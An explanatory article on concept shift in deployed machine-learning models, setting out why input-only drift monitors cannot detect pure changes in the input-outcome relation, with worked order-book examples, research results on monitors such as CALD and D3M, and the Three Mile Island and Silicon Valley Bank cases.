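# Concept shift in a crisis when AI inputs still look normal

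## What input monitors watch and what a crisis can change

A customer orders forty boxes of printer paper from a wholesaler every month, and the paper normally arrives on time. Then a port closes, carriers run short of drivers, and the next order arrives eleven days late, even though every field of the order form is the same as before. A machine-learning model that uses the form to predict whether the delivery will be on time makes the same prediction for this order as for the earlier ones, so it is wrong this time.

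Companies, hospitals and banks use models of this sort for many routine decisions, and they want a warning when the world no longer matches the data the model learned from. The easiest warning to get comes from an *input monitor*, an alarm that can sound at once because it uses only what the model receives and whatever the model computes from it. Comparing predictions with what really happened means waiting for the delivery to arrive or for the borrower to repay or default. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that when the wait is long, tracking a model's performance becomes impractical, and people fall back on inputs and predictions as indirect signs of trouble.

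### Inputs, outcomes and the ways they shift

The *input*, X for short, is what the model receives: here, the order form. The *outcome*, Y, is the fact the model tries to predict, or the result its action should bring about: here, whether the goods arrive late. P(X) is the mix of inputs, meaning the share of all orders that belongs to each kind. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is how often orders of a given kind arrive late. Their product describes how often every combination of order and outcome occurs:

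P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

Any change in the data is therefore a change in the mix, a change in the relation of outcome to input, or both.

A *covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). For example, a sales campaign might bring in more bulk orders, which still arrive late as often as before. A model that does badly on bulk orders will then make more mistakes because there are more of them.

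In a *label shift*, the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The idea suits problems where the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies it to medicine, where a condition can be common in one population and rare in another but look the same in both. In flu season, more patients have flu, but they cough as flu patients always have. The clinic sees more coughing patients, so the inputs change too, and a given cough is more likely to mean flu than it was in summer. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) observes that a label shift can alter P(Y|X) even though each class on its own behaves as before.

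A *concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), which means that identical inputs may have different labels at different times (*Drift Happens*, 2026). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of tax law. When the law changes, a taxpayer with the same income and deductions can go from compliant to non-compliant overnight, and the tax return may look the same. A concept shift is *pure* when P(X) does not change.

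The distinction matters because the right response to an alarm depends on it. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared several responses on artificial data streams. On a stream whose underlying rule changed halfway through, a model that was never updated reached 60.4% accuracy, and one retrained after each alarm reached 86.2%. On a stream where only the mix of inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 *checked outcomes* (cases whose true outcome someone has established) and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

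### Other names for the same shifts

The vocabulary is a mess, and anyone who reads a vendor's manual or a research paper on monitoring will need a translation.

| What changes | Name | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| P(X), but not P(Y\|X) | Covariate shift | Virtual drift, data drift, population drift |
| P(Y), but not the inputs typical of each outcome | Label shift | Prior probability shift |
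| P(Y\|X) | Concept shift | Real drift, concept drift, class drift |
| P(Y\|X), but not P(X) | Pure concept shift | Pure class drift; in some papers simply "real drift" or "concept shift" |

Of these terms, "concept drift" has the least consistent meaning. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so even a harmless covariate shift counts. Some authors use "concept shift" differently, for any abrupt change, and keep "drift" for slow ones, according to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023). "Virtual drift" sometimes covers every change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

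In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms and found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. They reserve "prior probability shift" for label shift, but three years later Webb and colleagues listed it as a common name for concept shift. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST still describe common terminology and validated methods as nascent. It is safer to check which probability has changed than to rely on the name.

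### How an input monitor works

Most input monitors follow one routine, which Hinder and colleagues divide into four stages. First, the operator picks a *reference set*, usually inputs from a period when the model worked well, and a window of recent inputs. Second, software summarises both, for instance as histograms. Third, it computes a distance between the summaries. Fourth, it converts that distance to a scale that can be compared with a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm if the result passes the threshold.

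Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes a commercial input monitor. For each feature (one field of the input, such as product type or country), the service calculates the share of cases with each value in the baseline data and in the latest production data. If the distance between the two sets of shares exceeds a threshold, the service emails the customer. The default threshold is 0.3 for every feature.

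A statistical test can replace the fixed threshold. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) divide the training data, a reference set and the recent inputs into equal numbers of batches. For each training batch, they measure its distance from a reference batch and from a recent batch. If the mix of inputs is unchanged, these two distances should be about equal on average. A t-test checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. They compare both sets with the training data because some distance measures are positive even for two samples from the same source, so a positive distance between the reference set and the recent inputs would not by itself show that the inputs had changed.

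Other monitors score inputs one at a time, either by their distance from the training data or by how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The second method is based on the theory that the spread is more even for unfamiliar inputs.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent monitor, CALD, for pretrained models that classify the rows of a table. CALD keeps a small set of past cases with known outcomes. When a new batch comes in, it briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on that batch while still getting the known cases right. These two aims conflict when the inputs are familiar, so the loss on the known cases (a measure of how wrong the model is) stays high, but they hardly interfere when the inputs are unfamiliar, and the loss drops. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower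 than nearly all the values recorded from many normal batches.

CALD is an input monitor because it uses no outcomes from the new batch. Any alarm that tracks the model's predictions, confidence or internal representations of the input is also an input monitor. The model computes all three from the input, so they add no new information about the outcome.

Recent inputs never match the reference set exactly, and the distance between them will sometimes pass the threshold by chance. The *false-alarm rate* is how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. With a statistical test, the operator sets this rate directly. A 5% significance level means an average of one false alarm in twenty tests when nothing has changed, or about eighteen a year for a monitor that runs daily. Nguyen and colleagues prove that CALD's rate, with its settings fixed in advance, is at most α + 1/(K + 1),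 where α is the chosen level and K is the number of normal batches on record. This limit is 6% when α = 5% and K = 99. Cerqueira and colleagues prefer to count false alarms per unit of time, which is more useful for a team that has to investigate each one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more changes.

A low false-alarm rate shows only that a monitor stays quiet when nothing has changed, and a monitor that never raises an alarm would have a rate of zero. One of the detectors Oda tested uses only inputs. It trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones and raises an alarm when the classifier succeeds. It gave no false alarms and caught a change in the mix of inputs within 1,000 cases, but it missed every change in the underlying rule. Better tuning would not have helped, because nothing computed from inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift.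 *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls this limit mathematical and not a shortcoming of engineering.

### An order book before and during a crisis

Suppose the wholesaler takes two kinds of order, routine and bulk, and the model's only input is the kind of order. The figures are invented.

| | Routine orders | Bulk orders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders before the crisis | 90% | 10% |
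| Late before the crisis | 5% | 20% |
| Share of orders in the crisis | 85% | 15% |
| Late in the crisis | 40% | 60% |

The model always predicts "on time". That sounds lazy, but before the crisis it is the best available guess, since both kinds of order arrive on time far more often than not. The model errs whenever an order is late, so its error rate is the overall share of late orders:

Before: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 4.5% + 2% = 6.5%

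In the crisis: 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 60% = 34% + 9% = 43%

Mistakes are now more than six times as frequent. Nearly all of the increase comes from the new late rates, and very little from the new mix of orders. Retraining would not help much, because the kind of order is no longer a good guide to delivery. A model trained on crisis orders would switch its prediction to "late" for bulk orders, keep "on time" for routine ones, and still be wrong on 40% of all orders.

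The inputs have barely changed. A monitor that checks orders one at a time flags none as unfamiliar, because routine and bulk orders were both common before the crisis. One of the distances that Google Cloud offers for categorical features is the largest change in any single category's share, which here is 0.05, a sixth of the default threshold. An alarm on the model's predictions does not go off either, because the model predicted "on time" for every order before the crisis and still does.

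A significance test is more sensitive. With a thousand orders from each period, a rise in bulk orders from 10% to 15% of the total is more than three standard errors and would probably set off the alarm. But the operator would learn only that bulk orders have gone up a little, which could also happen in a good month for the sales team.

The example is a concept shift with a small change of mix. Late deliveries have become far more common, but this is not a label shift in the strict sense because the makeup of late orders has also changed. Bulk orders made up 31% of late orders before the crisis and make up 21% during it. The example would count as a label shift under the looser definition in *Drift Happens*, which includes any change in P(Y).

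### When the outcomes stay the same and the harm grows

In the order book, the same form came to mean a different chance of delay. A crisis can also make lateness more harmful without changing any late rate, which is a case of *changed costs*. Flores and colleagues distinguish changed costs from shifts in the data. They point out that the ratio of costs at deployment may differ from the one used in training, so the threshold for acting may have to move.

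Suppose the wholesaler uses the late rates from before the crisis, 5% and 20%, to decide whether to warn a customer of a possible delay. A needless warning costs 10 euros of staff time, and an unannounced late delivery costs 30 euros. A warning is worthwhile when the chance of delay exceeds 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%, so the wholesaler shouldn't send any. If the goods are surgical gloves and hospitals are running out, an unannounced delay might cost 90 euros. The threshold then falls to 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%, and the wholesaler should send a warning for every bulk order.

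P(X) and P(Y|X) have not changed. If the model keeps predicting "on time", its error rate stays at 6.5%, but the average harm per order triples from 1.95 to 5.85 euros. A monitor that counted errors without weighting them by cost would show no change, even if it received every outcome promptly. When only costs have changed, the model's probabilities are still right and the rule for acting on them needs updating, whereas a change of meaning makes the probabilities themselves wrong, so new ones have to be learned.

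A pandemic or a financial crash can simultaneously change the mix of inputs, their meaning and the consequences of errors, and nobody controls how much each one changes. Customers may start ordering things they never ordered before, which an input monitor can detect. They may also keep ordering familiar items such as printer paper, which the monitor would not flag even if the meaning of those orders had changed. Evaluating an input monitor therefore requires estimating how much of the change in each plausible crisis would appear as unusual input.

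## Why monitoring inputs alone cannot reveal a pure concept shift

If a crisis changes how the inputs relate to outcomes but not the distribution of the inputs, every input monitor performs at chance. The four-step proof assumes nothing about how the monitor works, so it applies to a simple histogram as well as a neural network.

### The proof

A monitor receives a batch of inputs and either raises an alarm or stays quiet.

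1. The decision can depend on the new batch, on anything stored before the change (the reference set, the trained model, old cases with their outcomes) and on random numbers that the software draws. It cannot depend on the new outcomes, because an input monitor does not receive them.
2. The stored material stays the same, and the random numbers have no connection with the outcomes. The chance of an alarm therefore depends only on how probable each possible batch is.
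3. In a pure concept shift, P(X) does not change. If the inputs are independent draws from P(X), every possible batch is exactly as probable as before.
4. The chance of an alarm is therefore the same as when nothing has changed, which is the false-alarm rate, α:

P(alarm after a pure concept shift) = P(alarm when nothing has changed) = α

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off for 5% of batches both before and after the shift. If the wholesaler's share of bulk orders had stayed at 10%, this would be true even if every delivery were late. Collecting more inputs does not help, because step 3 applies to batches of any size. A more sensitive threshold raises the alarm rate equally in normal times and in the crisis, so it does not help either.

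A false alarm during a crisis can look like a detection. A monitor that runs one independent test a day at a 5% false-alarm rate will go off at least once in the first 30 days of a crisis with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An operator looking back might conclude that it detected the crisis, but it is just as likely to go off in 30 days without a crisis.

When inputs depend on one another, step 3 requires the whole sequence of inputs, including its order and timing, to keep the same distribution. For example, a crisis might leave the monthly mix of orders unchanged but bunch the bulk orders into a few days. A monitor that records timing could detect this change in the inputs, even though monthly shares would not show it.

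### Confidence, disagreement and embeddings

A model's confidence reflects how consistent the outcomes of similar cases were in its training data, so it need not fall when the model starts making mistakes. After a port closes, the model still gives an order a 95% chance of arriving on time if 95% of similar orders in the training data did.

The same reasoning applies to more elaborate signals. A monitor can count how often the predictions of several models trained on old data (an ensemble) disagree. It can also measure how far new embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent inputs inside a neural network, lie from those of the training data. Each of these signals is a function s(X) fixed before the shift, so if the distribution of X stays the same, the distribution of s(X) does too. Detecting the shift would require retraining one of the models on outcomes from after it, and the monitor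 would then no longer use inputs alone.

Explanations of a model's predictions are also functions of the input. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor built on Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the input fields that contributed to it. In one experiment, the correlation between two fields rose from 0 to 0.2 while each field's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 samples from each period, tests on the single fields detected no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), whereas tests on the explanations gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. This is an advantage over monitors that check one field at a time, but the correlation is part of P(X), so the monitor still detected a change in the inputs. Mougan and colleagues cite impossibility theorems about predicting model degradation and state that their method does not overcome them.

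*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes a direct test on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The test changed the relation between applications and repayment but left the applications unchanged. In every time window, four signals were identical with and without the change: the distributions of the features, the model's scores and its confidence, and the entropy of its predictions, which measures how undecided they are. The proof establishes only that alarm rates are equal, but here the readings themselves were equal because the same applications went through the monitor both times.

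### When the inputs change a little

A small change in the inputs gives a monitor a small chance to do better. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. Let P describe the batches before a change and Q the batches after it, and let d be the distance between them:

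d = the largest value of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all events A

"This batch sets off the alarm" is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than d:

Q(alarm) ≤ P(alarm) + d = α + d

If α is 5% and d is 0.1, no input monitor can catch the change in more than 15% of batches, and a real one may catch it in far fewer.

The distance d is measured between whole batches, so small differences between single inputs add up. If single inputs differ by a distance δ and are independent, batches of n inputs differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.001, d is at most 0.095 for a batch of 100 inputs, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate detects at most 14.5% of shifted batches. With 5,000 inputs, the limit on d is above 0.99 and barely restricts how many shifted batches a monitor could detect. For the wholesaler's order book, δ was 0.05, so with a thousand orders the limit did not prevent a significance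 test from detecting the extra bulk orders.

A similar limit applies to the damage. Whether the model's answer is wrong depends on both the input and the outcome, so accuracy can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of X and Y. (Nguyen and colleagues prove a looser version, with twice that distance.) In a pure concept shift, the distance between the old and new input distributions, which limits the alarm, is zero, while the distance between the joint distributions, which limits the damage, can be close to one.

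### A test with relabelled data

CALD, the monitor for pretrained table classifiers, is a good test of the theorem because it does much more than compare histograms. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying right on old cases with known outcomes, and it raises an alarm if the loss on the old cases is unusually low. In the main experiments, CALD took 50 small training steps per batch and compared the resulting loss with the losses from 50 normal batches. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the aim of contradicting predictions a weight of zero, detection fell to exactly chance level on all five datasets tested, so the signal comes from the conflict between the two aims.

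All the true outcomes in this procedure come from the old cases, so the proof applies. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on ten datasets by permuting the true labels of the new batch and leaving its inputs unchanged. With two classes, this swaps the labels, so a model that was right about 99% of the time becomes right about 1% of the time. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points.

They measured detection by the chance that CALD rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than a normal one, for which 0.5 is a coin toss. On nine of the ten datasets, the figure stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. For comparison, they also created label shifts. Five of the datasets show the pattern and its exceptions:

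| Dataset | Accuracy lost in the concept shift | Detection with no shift | Detection of the concept shift | Detection of the label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.2 points | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Credit Default | 66.5 points | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Bank Marketing | 82.7 points | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| UCI Heart | 52.2 points | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Covertype | 87.2 points | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

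Since CALD never receives the permuted labels, the result could hardly have been different. It confirms that the software behaves as the mathematics requires, and it is not independent evidence about real crises. The exception, Covertype, is instructive. Its sampling procedure drew rows by class, so relabelling slightly altered which rows ended up in the batch, and CALD reacted to that accidental change in the inputs. A vendor's demonstration in which an input monitor appears to catch a pure concept shift deserves a search for the same kind of leak. (The high figures for UCI Heart come from a quirk in its normal data, which made even unshifted batches look suspicious.)

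CALD detected the label shifts on seven of the ten datasets, with figures of 0.92 or more, even though the shifts hardly affected accuracy. It missed them on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the inputs typical of each class overlap so much that changing the class proportions barely alters P(X). So on most of these datasets, CALD gave a strong signal for a nearly harmless change but failed to detect a disastrous one.

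### What disagreement monitors can catch

CALD does much better when the harm comes from unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on 14 datasets with two pretrained models, TabPFN and TabICL, and classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the better of the two versions caught at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the seventh, UCI Heart. These results overstate CALD's reliability because they use the better version for each shift. On Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset, CALD caught every shifted batch with TabICL but only 19% with TabPFN.

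On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, accuracy fell by 83.5 points when the new rows came from different elevations, and CALD flagged every batch. Relabelling lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 87 points, but CALD would have had nothing to detect without the sampling accident.

Alarms from input monitoring are a poor guide to harm even for covariate shifts. On Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the real shifts did little or no damage, CALD raised an alarm for more than 90% of batches. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a covariate shift changes accuracy only by moving probability into or out of the region where the model is wrong, whereas a monitor without outcomes reacts to movement anywhere. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence before raising an alarm cut false alarms considerably. With TabPFN, the average rate at which CALD correctly raised no alarm on harmless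 shifts rose from 50% to 83%, while its detection rate for harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. This rule could suppress true alarms if the model is overconfident.

D3M, an earlier monitor by the same lead author, also uses disagreement (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*). It uses a model trained so that its last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each input. For each of many normal batches, D3M draws alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. It does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds nearly all the recorded ones. The alternatives should diverge where the training data did not determine the answer and agree elsewhere.

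With 50 inputs per batch and a 10% significance level, D3M detected 69% of shifted batches on heart-disease data from other hospitals, 74% on a remake of the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and 99% on Camelyon17. The heart-disease figure varied widely between runs. D3M seldom raised an alarm on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's performance had hardly dropped.

The paper proves guarantees for detection without labels, but they assume that the rule connecting inputs to outcomes stays the same, and a concept shift changes that rule. If the rule stays the same and the total variation distance between old and new data is at most κ, then a rise in disagreement of at least 2(κ + ε) implies a rise in errors, where ε is the models' small error rate on the old data. D3M can fail even when the rule is fixed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that its detection rate is only of the order of the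 false-alarm rate if the alternative models can disagree with the main model as much on old inputs as on new ones.

CALD has weaker theoretical support. Its theorem covers only inputs extremely far from the training data, and the condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The two training aims did conflict on nine of the ten, which plausibly explains the detection rates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

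How much the fixed-rule assumption matters depends on the subject. Mougan and colleagues point out that what a dog looks like stays the same from one dataset to another, whereas the change in buying behaviour before, during and after the Covid-19 pandemic is a concept shift. High detection rates on photographs and tissue slides are therefore weak evidence of how well detection will work in a crisis that changes how people and companies behave.

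### When a monitor reduces each case to one score

Some monitors can miss an enormous change even when they receive outcomes. A *conformal test martingale* scores how typical each case is, ranks that score among the earlier ones, and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. As long as the data keep the same distribution, the p-values spread evenly. The software places imaginary bets that the p-values will be uneven. If nothing has changed, no betting scheme gains on average, so a rapidly growing balance is evidence of a change.

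*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a change that such a monitor misses. The simulation drew 10,000 cases in which X and Y both averaged 0, then 10,000 in which X averaged 20 and Y averaged 10. The two groups form separate clouds on a plot, but the p-values stayed evenly distributed and the balance did not grow. A much smaller change, to averages of 2 for both, raised the balance above 10²⁵⁵.

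The move to averages of 20 for X and 10 for Y, which the monitor missed, was a covariate shift. In the original data, the best prediction of Y was half of X. The new averages fit that rule, so P(Y|X) did not change, and the model's predictions remained valid and just as precise. The move to averages of 2 and 2 was a concept shift because it broke the rule, which predicts a Y of 1 when X is 2. The monitor caught only the concept shift because it used outcomes: its score measured how probable the true outcome was given the input, and took no account of where the inputs lay. An input monitor would do the reverse. It would have caught the larger move at once, because X had moved by 20 standard deviations. Hallberg Szabadváry found that the martingale also caught this move after adding a second score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the old data.

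*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), a follow-up paper, generalizes the result. It proves that if cases are independent, no martingale built on a score can detect a shift that leaves that score's distribution unchanged. The paper demonstrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits, using no outcomes. The score was the classifier's confidence, a single number that discards nearly everything about an image's 784 pixels. For each digit in a test stream, the software found the five handwritten letters on which the classifier's confidence was closest to its confidence on the digit, and picked one at random. The martingale behaved just as it did for digits, although the resulting stream contained only letters. An ordinary stream of letters, without the matching, triggered it quickly.

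In one version of the follow-up's simulation, a monitor that uses outcomes still misses a concept shift because its score depends on the size of the prediction error but not on its direction. The errors keep their usual sizes, but nearly all of them are now in the same direction. For a delivery forecast, this would mean that shipments used to arrive a few days early about as often as a few days late, and now almost always arrive a few days late. P(Y|X) has changed, and a customer would notice, but the distribution of scores is the same as before. Outcomes help detect a concept shift only if the score reflects what changed about them, which in this case is the direction of the errors.

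Hallberg Szabadváry measures what a score discards using the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The divergence between the old and new data is exactly the sum of a part that appears in the scores and a part hidden among cases with equal scores. The same split applies to an input monitor, which keeps all of X and discards Y, so the hidden part is the change in P(Y|X).

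### Real shifts are seldom pure

Lukats and colleagues (2024) benchmarked detectors that use no outcomes. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, they found that these detectors could not detect a change in P(Y|X) unless the inputs changed as well. A practitioner may object that in practice the inputs nearly always do change, so pure concept shifts hardly exist outside simulations. Pandemics and financial crashes, for example, also change who applies for loans, what customers order and when.

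This objection is fair, and the theorem does not answer it. When the inputs change substantially, d can be close to 1 and the ceiling disappears. But step 2 of the proof still holds, and the chance of an alarm depends only on the new mix of inputs. Imagine two crises that change the wholesaler's mix of orders in the same way. In one, orders of each kind are late as often as before, and in the other most of them are late. An input monitor is equally likely to go off in both. The Lending Club experiment included such a pair. One scenario changed only the features, and another made the same changes to the features but also altered the outcomes. The monitor's readings gave no way to distinguish the two.

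An alarm is therefore evidence of changed meaning only if changes in the inputs and changes in meaning tend to occur together. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the meaning of the inputs changes in 2% of weeks, and the monitor goes off in 60% of those weeks and 20% of the others. After an alarm, the chance that the meaning has changed is

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.012 / 0.208 ≈ 6%

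A week without an alarm lowers the chance of a concept shift from 2% to about 1%. If the monitor goes off in 20% of weeks whether or not the concept has shifted, the chance stays at 2% with or without an alarm. The monitor is then useless for detecting concept shift, even though it may be detecting real changes in the inputs.

The operator has to estimate the 60% in this calculation from periods with both inputs and checked outcomes. It can't be derived from the theorem or from the detection rates of CALD and D3M, and an estimate from one crisis may not hold in the next. A concept shift can even coincide with fewer alarms. If a lockdown stops unusual orders and leaves only routine ones, a monitor that scores each order separately for unfamiliarity will go off less often, just as routine orders start arriving late. For a kind of crisis the operator has never recorded, the operator can only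 base an estimate on reasoning about how that crisis would affect the inputs.

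## Tracing in advance how a crisis would reach inputs, outcomes and costs

The wholesaler's order form has no field for whether the port is open. The port's status is part of the *hidden context* (C), the facts that affect outcomes but are not among the inputs. Souza and colleagues attribute pure concept shifts to changes in hidden context. An operator can therefore start reasoning about a future crisis by listing relevant facts that the model does not receive.

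### Averages over hidden context

A model that never receives C can only learn an average over the contexts in its training data:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C = c) · P(C = c|X)

The sum runs over every context c. Each term multiplies the chance of the outcome in one context by how often that context accompanies the input. Suppose routine orders arrive late 5% of the time when the port is open and 40% of the time when it is closed, and the port never closed in the years that supplied the training data:

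Training years: 1 × 5% + 0 × 40% = 5%

During a closure: 0 × 5% + 1 × 40% = 40%

No algorithm could have learned the 40% from these data, because they contain no order from a closure. The order form is the same in both cases, so outcomes change and inputs do not. (In loan applications, unrecorded differences in borrowers' quality can play the same role as the port.)

A few closures in the training data would help only slightly. If the port was closed on 2% of days, the model learns the average, 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%, and predicts it every day. This is right on average, but slightly too high on normal days and far too low during a closure.

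An order placed during a port closure had a 40% chance of delay even before anyone had seen a closure. Whether a crisis counts as a concept shift therefore depends on which inputs the model receives. If the port's status were an input, an input monitor could detect the closure.

Tabular data often lack facts of this kind. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied models that predict people's income, recent house moves and public health insurance from survey data. They trained models on one US state and tested them on another, in 7,650 combinations of states and tasks. They divided the loss of performance into a part due to a different mix of people and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcome, and found that the shifts were mainly of the second kind. Because the study compared places, it shows that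 tables often omit relevant context, but not how much of that context a crisis would change.

Sometimes many inputs together reveal a context that no single input does. Souza and colleagues give the example of motion sensors worn by unrelated people. If one person is eating, it may be lunchtime, so the others are more likely to be eating too. Similarly, a thousand order forms may contain evidence of a shortage even if each form looks normal.

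### Four questions for each event

The operator can now go through plausible events one by one. For each event, the operator names the context that would change and asks four questions about every kind of input the model handles:

1. Does the event change individual inputs?
2. Does it change their number, timing or combination?
3. Does it change outcomes for the same input?
4. Does it change the cost of an error?

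A monitor that scores inputs one at a time may detect a change in individual inputs. It can detect a change in their number, timing or combination only if it records that quantity. Many monitors compare the share of inputs in each category, so they would give the same reading for 100 orders as for 1,000 in the same proportions. A yes to question 3 means a concept shift, and a yes to question 4 means changed costs.

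Here are the answers for three inputs, each with one event:

| | Email asking to postpone a payment | Routine order | Water-level reading in a cooling system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Banks stop lending to small firms | A port closes | A valve sticks open and coolant escapes |
| Individual inputs | Same wording as before | Same form as before | High, which normally means plenty of water |
| Number, timing or combination | Many customers write in the same week | No change at first; repeat orders may follow | The level rises while the pressure falls |
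| Outcomes for the same input | More customers never pay | More deliveries are late | A high level no longer means enough coolant |
| Cost of an error | Higher if the supplier is also short of cash | Higher if the goods are urgent | Higher if the system has more heat to remove |

In a normal year, a customer who asks for two more weeks to pay usually pays in the end, and a model that handles such requests can safely grant most of them. After banks stop lending, the same polite email may come from a firm that is about to fail. A monitor that checks one email at a time would find nothing unusual, but a weekly count of requests could rise from five to forty. Trouble with the routine order is harder to detect, since neither the form nor the number of forms changes on the day the port closes. To detect the closure, the operator needs another source of information, such as delivery times or news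 from the port.

To design a monitor, the operator needs to estimate roughly how large each effect would be and when it would appear. A weekly count, for example, is useful only if the crisis changes it by more than its normal variation. The people who handle the cases are often the best source for these estimates. If nobody knows whether an event would change the inputs, it is prudent to assume that the monitor would miss it.

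### Three Mile Island

The water-level reading in the table comes from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. People interpreted the instruments, but they made the kind of inference a model makes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the accident almost minute by minute.

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer maintained that pressure. It was normally a little over half full of water, with steam above. Operators could not see how much water covered the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. A high level normally meant that the whole system had plenty of water.

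Shortly after 4 a.m., several pumps failed. The cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as intended. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room misled the operators because it showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, according to the President's Commission.

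Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply, and emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. So about two and a half minutes after the pumps started, one operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

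Soon afterwards, water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose further while the core was losing coolant. The operators took the rising level as more evidence of too much water and began to drain some. Over 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity. The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps running at full flow.

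This was not a pure concept shift, because the combination of inputs was unusual. George Kunder, a superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, testified that he had never seen the water level go to the top of its range while the pressure was low. A monitor that compared the two readings could have detected this. An alarm on the level alone might have made things worse, since a warning of high water would have reinforced the operators' mistake. The control room also displayed pressure and temperature, but the President's Commission found that nothing there directly indicated that the two readings together meant the water was turning to steam.

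Other signals were also available:

| Time | Signal | Cause | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | Drain pipe behind the relief valve as hot as 285°F | Hot coolant escaping | Put it down to leftover heat |
| 4:11 | High water in the containment building's sump | The drain tank had overflowed | Later stopped the sump pumps, not knowing where the water came from |
| 4:20 | Neutron count above normal | Steam bubbles in the core | Did not recognise the cause |
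| Shortly after 5:00 | Coolant pumps shaking violently | Pumps moving steam as well as water | Shut the pumps down to protect them |
| About 6:00 | Radiation alarms | Fuel rods had ruptured | Closed a backup valve at 6:22 |

The drain pipe's temperature should have been the best clue that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe was often at about 198°F on ordinary days, so the crew had learned to disregard it. An input monitor can likewise miss a problem if its reference set includes a period when something was already wrong.

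More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The answer in the table's row on combinations therefore covers only what could be detected. Someone would still have had to choose the combination beforehand and explain what an alarm on it meant.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

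A bank run shows up in total withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. On 8 March 2023, its parent company announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion were waiting on 10 March, when the state regulator took over the bank. These figures come from the official inquiry by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

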